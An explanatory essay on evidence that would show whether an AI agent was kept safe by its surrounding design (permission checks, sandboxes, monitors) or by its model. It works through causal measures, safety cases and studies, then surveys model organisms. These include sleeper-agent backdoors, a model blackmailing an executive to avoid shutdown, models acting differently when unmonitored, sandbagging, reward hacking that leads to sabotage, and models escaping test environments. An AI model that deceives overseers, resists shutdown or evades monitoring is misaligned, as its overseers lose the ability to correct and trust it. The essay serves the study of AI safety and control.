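# What evidence would show that an AI system was made safe by its design rather than by understanding of the model inside

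## What is being claimed when a design is credited with an AI system's safety?

An AI system is safe by design when features of the system around its AI model prevent harm. These features limit the information the model receives, the actions it can take and what those actions can affect. In alignment, the other main approach to AI safety, developers train the model itself to pursue the goals they intend. Nobody can yet explain in detail how a large AI model produces its behaviour. The design approach is attractive because it might make a system safe without solving that problem, one of the hardest in the field.

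It is hard to show that a design made a system safe, because a clean safety record may be due to the design, the model or luck, and the record looks the same in each case.

### One record, several explanations

Suppose a company gives a mailbox and a payment card to an AI agent, a model that can use software tools as well as write text. The agent writes to suppliers, books travel and pays invoices. A small program called a permission check inspects each action before it runs. It allows payments under $500 to approved suppliers, holds other payments for a human to approve, and blocks email to addresses outside the company's contact list. The agent runs for a year, and nobody reports a fraudulent payment or a leaked document.

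In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made such a check the default on several subscription plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that screens each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

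At least five explanations fit the company's quiet year:

- The check blocked harm. The model requested a bad payment or message, and the check stopped it.
- The model never attempted harm, and would have behaved just as well with no check in place.
- The model was incapable of harm. It could not have carried out a fraud even with an open account.
- No occasion arose. No forged invoice came in, and nothing confidential passed through the mailbox.
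- Harm went unseen. Money or documents left the company and nobody noticed.

Several of these can be true in the same year, for different actions. Out of 40,000 actions, the check might have stopped three bad payments, while the model did no damage in a thousand other cases where it could have. The check can also change the model's later behaviour. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user after a block, so some of the good behaviour that follows is partly due to the check.

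However, a check can exist without preventing anything. Claude Code's older default asked users to approve every command and file change, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests all day stop looking closely at them. If the human in the example approves every payment over $500 without reviewing it, that part of the check only delays the payments.

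Unseen harm is probably the easiest of the five to forget. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in January. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, warn that in the most severe scenarios, incidents after deployment may be impossible to detect or trace to their cause.

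Researchers have also drawn these distinctions in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. An incapable model fails to meet the first condition and a well-disposed one the second, while a working check and a quiet year both remove the opportunity that the third requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, and calls the deployment context, the resources within the system's reach and its permissions "extrinsic" ones. It recommends acting on the extrinsic factors first, because experts have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level.

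They define a propensity as what a system tends to do under real conditions, with its safety mechanisms in place. A system could therefore have a low propensity for fraud because its model would never steal or because the permission check holds the model back. The definition is reasonable for describing deployed systems, but it merges the two explanations that matter most in deciding whether to credit the design.

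*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating them. It sorts arguments for safety into inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it could not do so because of the control measures around it), trustworthiness (it could, but behaves well) and deference (credible AI advisors vouch for it). The scheme does not include a lack of occasions or unseen harm, and it doesn't need to, because these explain why a record looks good and no developer would offer them as reasons why a system is safe.

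### The parts of the system

The model in the example is a *component*, a part whose workings remain unexplained. Its *internals* are its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the computations that use them, and any goals or dispositions these amount to. *Internal understanding* is knowledge of how the internals produce behaviour. Researchers seek it mainly through *interpretability*, the study of a model's inner workings.

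The *scaffold* is the software around the component. It gives the model prompts, tools and memory, and routes the model's outputs. An *architectural constraint* is any feature outside the model, such as the permission check, that limits what the model can see, do or affect. A *monitor* is a program, another model or a person that watches the model's actions or reasoning. It counts as an architectural constraint if it can block what it observes as well as flag it.

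A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox, like any constraint, works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. For example, when an agent program called IronClaw calls a tool directly, the tool runs in a sandbox where it can open files only in the agent's workspace and contact only listed web addresses. The sandbox does not cover tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server, a common kind of connector to outside services. A similar program, NemoClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which removes most of this concern.

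A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long relied on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument otherwise. For the email agent, the objective might be a cap on yearly losses. The argument would be that every payment passes through the check and that the check refuses the dangerous ones, and the evidence would include test results and a code review. The scope would name this model, these limits and this mailbox, so a company that swapped in a newer model would have to reassess whether the case still applied. Critics say, as the paper acknowledges, that safety cases can create false assurance because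 good ones are hard to write and review.

Finally, a *model organism* is a model that researchers have given a known flaw, such as a harmful goal, so that they can test safety methods on it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) traces the research programme to a 2023 proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to study misalignment through minimal examples. If the email agent runs on a model known to attempt fraud, the model's good intentions cannot explain a clean record. It is unclear whether an artificial flaw resembles a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues in which interpretability results from model organisms varied strongly and unpredictably with their training recipe.

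### Two claims that come apart

Someone who credits the design with the company's year without incident could be making either of two claims. The *causal claim* is that the constraint, and not the model's own disposition, prevented harm that year. The *justification claim* is that people are justified in believing the system is safe, usually for the next year, even if they don't understand the model's internals.

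The causal claim can be true while the justification claim is false. Suppose the check stopped eleven fraudulent payments, all to unknown recipients, that would otherwise have gone through. The causal claim is then true, because the check prevented the harm. But suppose the agent can also edit the bank details of approved suppliers through a tool whose calls bypass the check, and no engineer has examined that tool. The eleven successes are then poor grounds for confidence, because nobody has any reason to think the twelfth attempt will go through the check.

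A design can also justify confidence in a system's safety without having prevented any harm. Suppose the model requested nothing harmful all year, so the check had nothing to stop. The bank limits the card to $2,000 a month, engineers have verified that the agent has no other access to money, and the company can afford to lose the full amount. The company can then be confident that the agent will not ruin it, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

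The justification claim can hold even when the design deserves no credit. If thorough tests showed that the model could not commit fraud in any realistic setting, the company could be confident without interpretability research or a check. Buhl and colleagues use this inability argument in their sketch of a safety case for 2024 AI systems. The argument becomes weaker as models improve. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored below their usual level on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

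In practice, people use evidence for one claim to support the other. For example, a vendor cites the eleven blocked payments as a reason to raise the spending limit. Those payments are evidence for the causal claim, but only the justification claim would support a higher limit.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

The strongest advocates of design come from safety engineering. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge the field to pursue "safe use of AI" and give up on "safe AI". They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while the system runs. They want policymakers to require or reward external monitoring, diversity among components, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications.

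Bloomfield and Rushby propose moving the burden of understanding from the model, where they think nobody can meet it, to the guards and the architecture, where conventional engineering sometimes can. They say that testing is not enough and that engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. Their earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), gives a simple reason. If a system runs for some number of hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failure is only about even.

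The 2024 report is also less absolute than the slogan. It places assurance arguments on a spectrum according to how much "credit" they take for the good behaviour of the AI components. At one end the argument takes none, and at the other it rests entirely on those components. The report finds merit in both perspectives. It concedes that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly perceive the road without using AI itself, which would give the guard some of the opacity it was meant to make up for.

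Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, draw the same distinction for machines that control physical processes. In their example, a car uses AI image analysis for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings. Collision avoidance runs separately, on radar or laser sensors and simple rules. If the AI misjudges the traffic, the collision avoidance intervenes, so an error that might have made the car dangerous only makes it unreliable. Reactor trip systems and railway signals that default to "stop" follow the same principle.

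They are careful about what this demands of everything that is not AI. Where a plant already has an independent safety function, engineers need only show that adding the AI leaves that function unaffected. Where it has none, a monitor must hand control back to the older control logic whenever the AI steers badly, and the safety argument has to establish three things:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system reaches an unsafe state.
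- The older logic can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the older logic to fail.

This carries over fairly well to an agent's payments, but much less well to its email. An unsafe payment has features that a short program can test, such as the amount and the recipient, and refusing it is a workable fallback. A message to an approved supplier, however, can give away a trade secret in ordinary prose. No short rule picks out such messages, and nobody can recall one after it has gone. Winther and Fredriksen make their second arrangement depend on how fast the process can change state, and email changes state at once. Bloomfield and Rushby put general-purpose agents at the far end of their range, where people struggle to specify correct behaviour or to check for it, and they expect that checking such systems will often take more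 AI. The case for safe use is therefore strongest where someone can write down what counts as harm, which is not true of many of the tasks companies want agents to do.

Practitioners have independently arrived at a similar attitude. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields that included telecommunications, defence and banking, and found four ways of establishing trust. Some organisations watch outcomes, some rely on staged validation and quality gates, and some accept a tolerable rate of error and monitor for drift. The fourth way, "containment-based trust", treats the model as fundamentally untrusted and places trust in the architecture around it. In the clearest case, a national government's digital platform masks citizens' personal data before the model receives it, so the model cannot leak the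 raw data, whatever its disposition. A telecommunications architect wanted a related safeguard, in which one AI system produces the code and another produces the guardrails that check it.

The interviews are good evidence of how such people decide to trust a system, but they are not evidence that containment has prevented harm, which the study was not designed to measure. Bosch and colleagues also stress the expense of containment, which can require duplicate models, segregated data and more complicated infrastructure. At the government platform, about 94 per cent of development staff used generative AI daily while its governance was still catching up, and containment made that tolerable.

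Anthropic takes a different view in its 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models reached real systems from test environments that should have been sealed. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but writes that "secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. Of the two claims, Anthropic accepts that the missing constraint made the causal difference but denies that constraints alone can justify confidence. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in their good character being counted as a safeguard, but its point about layers holds regardless, because constraints do fail, sometimes through a simple configuration error.

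The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby also want defence in depth, so that no single failure causes an accident. Both camps could accept the view of Uuk and colleagues that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that an unaligned one may too if the safety measures are strong enough. They disagree about whether the model's own good behaviour can be one of the layers. Counting it as a layer requires evidence about the model, which brings back the question of its internals. Otherwise the guards have to prevent accidents on their own, including when handling the emails that no rule can sort.

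### What evidence would have to do

A year without reported harm cannot settle this, and elementary probability shows why. For two explanations A and B and an observation E,

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B)).

The last ratio measures how far the observation favours A over B. If E is the quiet year, each of the five explanations makes E nearly certain, so the ratio for any pair is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The year does count against a sixth possibility, that the agent did frequent and visible damage. A longer quiet record would also make it less believable that no occasion ever arose, since a decade without one forged invoice would be strange. But it still couldn't distinguish a working check from a harmless model.

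The log of refused actions is more useful. A refused payment to an unknown account is much more likely if the model attempted fraud than if it never did, although the payment may have been legitimate. An empty log is much weaker evidence. The model may have been harmless, incapable of fraud, or without an opportunity for it that year, or the check may have had a gap that let money out undetected.

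Evidence can decide between the explanations only where they predict different observations, and usually someone has to create those conditions on purpose. The company could run a sealed copy of the agent with simulated money, put a forged invoice in the mailbox, switch off the check and record every transfer. Fraudulent payments should now go through if the check had been blocking them, but not if the model had been harmless all along.

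## How can one tell whether the design or the model prevented the harm?

The sealed test of the email agent compares the same model with its permission check on and off. If no fraud occurs either way, the company still cannot tell whether the model was honest or incapable, the forgery was poor, or a transfer was missed.

Adding a second model resolves much of this uncertainty, provided it is a model organism about as capable as the first and known to attempt fraud. Running both models with the check on and off gives four harm rates. In the invented figures below, a run is one task from start to finish, such as processing a morning's invoices, and a run is harmful if money goes to the wrong place.

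| | Constraint off | Constraint on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Misaligned model | 40% | 0.5% |

A year of deployment fills only one of these cells, the one for the ordinary model with the constraint on. At a harm rate of 0.05 per cent, the company would probably see no harm in a few hundred runs, and it would have nothing to compare that result with. Occasionally a constraint goes missing by accident, which fills a second cell. Filling the bottom row almost always requires a deliberate experiment.

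The misaligned model with the constraint off is a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear if the test works. If it also showed no harm, the test would be worthless, because either the tasks offered no opportunity for fraud, the model could not commit it, or nobody was detecting it. A rate of 40 per cent rules out all three problems for this set of tasks, at least if the training that gave the second model its harmful goal did not also change its abilities.

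With the constraint off, the rate of harm is 40 per cent for the misaligned model and 0.1 per cent for the ordinary one, so the ordinary model's own behaviour prevents most of the harm. Turning the constraint on cuts the misaligned model's rate to 0.5 per cent, so the constraint can prevent most of the harm too.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, defined two measures that suit this table. The *probability of necessity* is the share of safe runs with the constraint on that would have been harmful without it. The *probability of sufficiency* is the share of harmful runs with the constraint off that the constraint would have made safe.

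Both definitions depend on how a run would have gone if its constraint had been added or removed, which nobody can observe because each run either has the constraint or lacks it. Frequencies alone therefore do not determine either figure, as Tian and Pearl (2013) point out in *Probabilities of Causation*. Two assumptions make the figures calculable. *Exogeneity* means that whether a run gets the constraint is unrelated to how that run would turn out with or without it, and random assignment achieves this. *Monotonicity* means that the constraint never turns a safe run into a harmful one.

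Take 1,000 runs of the misaligned model. With the constraint on, 5 are harmful, and by monotonicity those 5 would be harmful with it off as well. With the constraint off, 400 are harmful. So 5 runs are harmful either way, 395 are harmful only without the constraint, and the remaining 600 are safe either way. With the constraint on, 995 runs are safe, and 395 of them owe their safety to it:

necessity = 395 / 995 ≈ 0.40

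With the constraint off, 400 runs are harmful, and the constraint would have saved 395 of them:

sufficiency = 395 / 400 ≈ 0.99

In terms of the harm rates in the table, the general formulas are

necessity = (rate off − rate on) / (1 − rate on)

sufficiency = (rate off − rate on) / rate off

The formula for sufficiency is the same as the one for vaccine efficacy, the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the rate of a disease.

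Necessity is only 0.40, even for a constraint this good, because the misaligned model attempts nothing harmful in most runs, and those runs would have been safe without the constraint. Tian and Pearl mention a rule that courts have often used, under which an exposure is legally responsible for an injury if it more than doubles the risk, which corresponds to a necessity above one half. Safe runs are only about 1.66 times as common with the constraint on as with it off. A court that applied the rule to prevention would conclude that any particular safe run would probably have been safe without the constraint, even though the model does damage in two out of five runs with the constraint off.

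For the ordinary model, necessity is about 0.0005, so the constraint accounts for about one safe run in 2,000. If the model never attempted harm, necessity would be zero however strong the constraint was. Necessity is therefore the right measure for the causal claim about the company's quiet year, which concerns the particular model and constraint that were running, but it is a poor measure of the constraint itself.

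A safety case that rests on design needs sufficiency. It has to show what happens if the model turns out worse than everyone hopes, and necessity has no bearing on that. Under the same two assumptions,

rate on = rate off × (1 − sufficiency)

If nobody knows how often the model would cause harm when unconstrained, the company can assume a rate of 100 per cent. With a sufficiency of 0.9875 (the unrounded figure), 1.25 per cent of runs would still end in harm. The company can calculate this cap on risk without knowing the model's disposition.

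The cap is only as reliable as the 0.9875 figure, which describes one misaligned model on one set of tasks. A model that used the unchecked tool for editing bank details would bypass the constraint entirely. The cap might also be too high to be useful. Over 40,000 runs, 1.25 per cent allows up to 500 losses. A company could perhaps tolerate that many at $20 each, but certainly not at $20,000 each.

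### When the assumptions fail

Companies seldom assign constraints at random, so a simple comparison of runs with and without a constraint can mislead. Suppose a company puts its check only on agents that deal with new suppliers, which are riskier and account for half of all runs, and finds a harm rate of 0.5 per cent both with and without the check. The comparison suggests that the check has no effect. If the company then switches the check off everywhere in a sealed copy and the overall rate rises to 2 per cent, the rate for new suppliers must have risen to 3.5 per cent, because the half that never had the check stays at 0.5. The check was therefore preventing harm in 3 per cent of the runs with new suppliers, and its necessity there is about 0.03 instead of zero.

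Tian and Pearl give a general formula for this correction. It requires both records from ordinary use and experimental results, so a company with only deployment logs, however long, cannot use it to calculate necessity.

Monotonicity is harder to guarantee, because a constraint can itself cause harm. A check that stops a series of payments halfway might lead to a supplier being paid twice when someone restarts the job. A blocked agent might find another route to its goal that does more harm than the original one. Random assignment does not rule this out, because it balances the two arms but each run still happens under only one condition.

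Without assuming monotonicity, the same data give a range instead of a single figure. For the misaligned model the range is narrow, with sufficiency between 0.9875 and 1 and necessity between 0.397 and 0.402. For the ordinary model, sufficiency could be anything from 0.5 to 1. At the low end, the constraint prevents harm in half of the runs that would have gone wrong and causes none. At the high end, it prevents harm in all of them, but causes harm in one otherwise safe run for every two it saves. The harm rates are the same at both ends, but an engineer would need to make the constraint catch more harmful runs in the first case and stop it from causing harm in the second.

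### Rare harm needs a great many runs

The top row of the table is also expensive to fill. Suppose the company wants to detect the difference between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent with the usual standards, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, the standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

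n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. Here the formula gives

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0014988 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

The company would need about 94,000 runs in total and would expect about 47 harmful runs without the constraint and 23 or 24 with it. These runs would establish only that the constraint makes some difference to the ordinary model.

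It also assumes perfect scoring. If the reviewer wrongly marks one safe run in 1,000 as harmful, the measured rates become roughly 0.2 and 0.15 per cent. The difference is the same size as before but noisier, so the number of runs needed per arm rises to about 110,000.

For the misaligned model, the formula gives about 13 runs per arm. The approximation is unreliable for such small numbers, but a few dozen runs would be plenty to show that the constraint has an effect. The main practical reason to test with misaligned models is that they make the harmful event common enough to study.

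Measuring how well the constraint works takes more runs than detecting that it works. After thirteen harmless runs with the constraint on, the true harm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate is 40 per cent with the constraint off, sufficiency could be as low as about one half. Supporting a sufficiency of 0.99 in a safety case takes hundreds or thousands of runs with the constraint on, but only a handful with it off.

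### When either safeguard would have been enough

Necessity and sufficiency are measured as shares of many runs, but people also want to know about particular cases, such as why no money went missing on 3 March. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes the standard legal approach, the but-for test, as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. As the paper states it, an act causes an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened but for the act.

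Suppose that on 3 March the model ignored a forged invoice, and that the check would have refused the payment anyway. The money would have been safe without the check, and also safe with a dishonest model as long as the check was there. Neither the check nor the model's honesty passes the but-for test, yet the money would have been lost if both had been missing. This is a case of *overdetermination*, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines as any case in which something counts as a cause under a theory of causation but fails the but-for test.

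Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, introduce the problem with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A gets there first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so a little later. Most people call fire A the cause, although the house would have burned without it. Halpern and Pearl look for dependence under a contingency, which means they change something else about the situation and then apply the but-for test. If nobody had started fire B, whether the house burned would have depended on fire A. They restrict which contingencies count, because otherwise fire B would also count as a cause by the same reasoning.

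For the email agent, this means testing each safeguard with the other switched off. Whether the money is lost depends on the check when the model is misaligned, and on the model's honesty when the check is off, so both count as causes. These contingencies appear in the two-by-two table. The bottom row shows what the check does without the model's good behaviour, and the left-hand column shows what the model's good behaviour does without the check.

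Many people will object that this gives the check too much credit, since it had nothing to stop that day. Philosophers call this problem *bogus prevention*. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) analyses a version in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's drink, but the assassin never adds the poison. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, just as the money is safe if the model holds back or the check acts. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, but most people would say that it wasn't.

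*Graded Causation and Defaults* deals with this by considering how normal each contingency is. A contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world with a poisoner in it may not be, and in that case the antidote gets no credit. According to a footnote, some readers found nothing unusual in an assassin poisoning a drink, and the same dispute would arise over AI. The company is trying to find out whether an attempt at fraud would be abnormal for this model, so it cannot assume the answer when deciding what gets credit.

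*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later changed the definition so that the antidote and the assassin's restraint form a cause together, and each is only part of it. For the agent, this corresponds to the diagonal of the table. Removing the check alone or the model's honesty alone changes nothing on 3 March, but removing both loses the money. I think a joint cause is the most natural description of two working safeguards.

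The theory is still developing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including an extension to systems that behave partly at random, as language models usually do.

Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts depend on which events the analyst chooses to represent. They consider this a strength because it focuses debate on whether the analyst has described the situation well. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) uses this freedom to treat the antidote more simply. It adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, so the antidote is a cause of survival only if it did.

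### Counting attempts as well as harm

To tell whether the design or the model prevented harm, an engineer can log every blocked attempt separately from the final outcome. The check prevented harm on a day when it refused a fraudulent payment, but not on a day when the model requested nothing harmful, although the check may still have been a good safeguard to have.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built an experiment around this distinction. They gave two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a simulated bank ledger. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. Each model received the same prompts in three conditions:

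- It had no tools and could only reply in text.
- It could make transfers, and the simulation recorded violations but let them go through.
- It could make transfers, and the simulation blocked forbidden ones and logged the attempts.

There were 1,500 runs. The prompts were ordinary requests, some of which were ambiguous, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or stressed an emergency.

Without tools, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. Mistral did in 2 per cent of runs with claims of authority and 18 per cent of runs with arithmetic or emergencies, which contradicts the abstract's statement that both models complied perfectly. With tools, Llama attempted or completed violations in 85 per cent of runs with ambiguous prompts and 63 per cent of runs with plain ones. Mistral's rates were 76 per cent and zero. The models' written answers were a poor guide to what they would do with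 an account.

On the arithmetic prompts, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of runs with blocking and completed them in 41 per cent of runs without it. These figures don't support their conclusion that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions, because the 41 per cent comes from runs with no enforcement.

The gap may come from how the runs were counted. The design had 50 runs per type of prompt in each condition, but the paper gives these percentages for 100 runs. If the 100 combine both conditions with tools, a violation could be completed in only 50 of them. Forty-one completed violations out of 50 is 82 per cent, so Llama may have misbehaved equally often with and without blocking.

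On that reading, the harm rate was 82 per cent with the constraint off and zero with it on, for a sufficiency of 1. But the paper acknowledges that it assumes the simulated block detects every prohibited action, so the experiment could hardly have given any other result. The study measures how often models attempt violations, not how well a real check would stop them. In one of its examples, Llama or Mistral split a $2,000 payment into two transfers of $1,000. A check that only compared each transfer with the cap would have let both through.

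That example also shows how difficult it is to switch off a constraint without changing anything else. The model split the payment when the simulation allowed violations, but requested the full $2,000 when the simulation would block that request. Yu and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness and report that the model received identical information in both conditions, so its first request should have been the same. Something else probably differed, and in a real test, researchers who didn't notice such a difference could wrongly attribute its effect to the constraint.

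### Controls, formats and averages

Some studies credit design with good behaviour without running the system with the constraint removed. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that a system of unreliable AI agents can be reliable, as human institutions can, by separating roles and restricting information. Waites built a writing system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The third agent has no function for retrieving the sources, so the architecture enforces this restriction whether or not the agent cooperates.

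Across 474 tasks, the checking agent judged that 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed contained fabrication. Among 98 projects with complete review cycles, quality scores rose by an average of 25 points out of 100. All the agents ran on one family of models, Claude 4.5, and every task used the full design. All 474 tasks therefore belong in the same cell of the two-by-two table, the one for an ordinary model with the constraint on.

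The results therefore cannot show that separating the agents improved anything. A single agent that drafted, checked and revised its own work might have done as well, and so might three agents that could open the sources but were told to ignore them. The results also do not show that the checking agent was right. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but accepting or rejecting drafts by coin flip would produce about the same split. The rise in scores is partly a result of the procedure, because the system keeps revising a document until the third agent gives it at least 85.

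Waites also describes a task that was impossible to do honestly, because it required a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The drafting agent invented material at first, but by its fourth attempt it refused and suggested alternatives. Waites describes this behaviour as uninstructed, but the agent's instructions explicitly forbid fabrication, so it may have been following them belatedly. Waites concedes that the study cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of instruction-following, and proposes both missing comparisons as future work.

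Those comparisons would not need many more runs. If enforced separation cut the share of finished documents containing fabrication from 20 per cent to 10, about 200 tasks per arm would be enough to detect the drop. That is fewer tasks in total than Waites ran. Completed tasks cost an average of 29 cents each. The larger expense would be paying independent reviewers to decide which documents contain fabrication.

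*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested scaffolds against a comparison condition. Six leading models from early 2026 answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy could then revise. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls to the model, and combined the results. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and sensible refusal of requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which limits the temptation to choose an analysis for its result.

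In 60,112 evaluations, the models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, about 75 per cent with each of the first two scaffolds, and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. The type of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark.

Design may still be important to safety, because a scaffold isn't necessarily an architectural constraint. None of these scaffolds could block an action, and even the critic could only advise. There were also no actions to block, since the models only answered questions.

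The average change is also small partly because large changes in individual models offset each other. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of independent answers from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent for Llama 4. These two changes differ by 35.6 points, but the average across the five models with usable data moved by 0.4 points.

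Much of the apparent harm from map-reduce came from the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split the questions into separate calls. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. In another experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so that gap may be partly due to the scoring. A test of a constraint has the same weakness if turning the constraint on also changes the model's input or how its answers are scored.

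Gringras's control questions, which tested factual knowledge about AI, show why it is risky to assume that a scaffold can only make answers worse. Under the map-reduce scaffold, 30.9 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some of the switching may have been random variation. Still, anyone who made that assumption would have concluded from the average that the scaffold affected fewer than one answer in 100.

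The study's size also shows how hard it is to measure rare harm. Gringras planned for 500 questions per group, enough to detect a fall of about 5.8 percentage points from a baseline of 90 per cent. The whole study had 60,112 evaluations, well short of the 94,000 runs needed to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent for one model and one constraint. Gringras also had a second AI judge re-score some answers, and it agreed with the first on about 95 per cent of them, which is far too imprecise to detect differences that small.

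The opposite results for Opus and Llama also matter for the bottom row of the table. If the same scaffold can make one model worse and another better on identical questions, a constraint that stops 99 per cent of one misaligned model's attempts at harm may stop a much smaller share of another's. A company that wants to rely on that figure should measure it with several misaligned models that attempt harm in different ways.

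## What can tests with deliberately misaligned models show?

The evidence in the bottom row of the two-by-two table can be no better than the misaligned models used to produce it. Researchers usually have to make those models themselves, and how they make them can distort the test.

The term *model organism* comes from biology, and the US National Institutes of Health formally recognized it in 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) proposed building such models in AI because researchers had almost no strong empirical evidence about AI systems that trick their training process or their operators.

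The method researchers use today began with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the deceptive behaviour survived standard safety training. Training designed to remove it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe while keeping the backdoor. If safety training can fail in this way, it makes sense to ask how well a constraint would contain a model that is still misaligned.

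Much of the later work has instead used deliberately misaligned models to test auditors. In 2025, for example, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and teams found it without having been told about it. A model used to test a constraint needs different properties.

### Making a model misbehave

The easiest method is to write the flaw into the model's instructions. Clymer, Yu and colleagues, in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, gave a model the job of answering a company's email and the long-term goal of advancing American interests. The model then learned that the company was becoming more international in outlook and was therefore about to shut it down. It tried to blackmail the chief executive in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt said that someone was monitoring it, and in 60 per cent otherwise.

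Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, puts the flaw into the model's weights. Clymer, Yu and colleagues trained one model to agree with users' false beliefs when a tag marked the conversation as unmonitored, and to correct them when the tag marked it as monitored. They trained another on invented documents in which AI weapons killed civilians and interest in AI safety declined. They did not train that model to deceive, but the training strengthened its objections to military AI, which led it to fake good behaviour.

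Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can also make it misbehave much more generally, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Early model organisms of this kind often gave incoherent answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports raising the share of coherent answers from 67 to 99 per cent.

Training on tasks that reward cheating comes closest to how a flaw might arise by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. If the model can get a high score without doing the task, it may learn to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also committed sabotage and cooperated with malicious users.

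That result does not always carry over to other models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce it with openly available models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that their models consistently learned to cheat but showed wider misalignment less consistently. A company therefore can't assume that a model trained to cheat on coding tasks will also steal from a mailbox.

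### What makes the test informative

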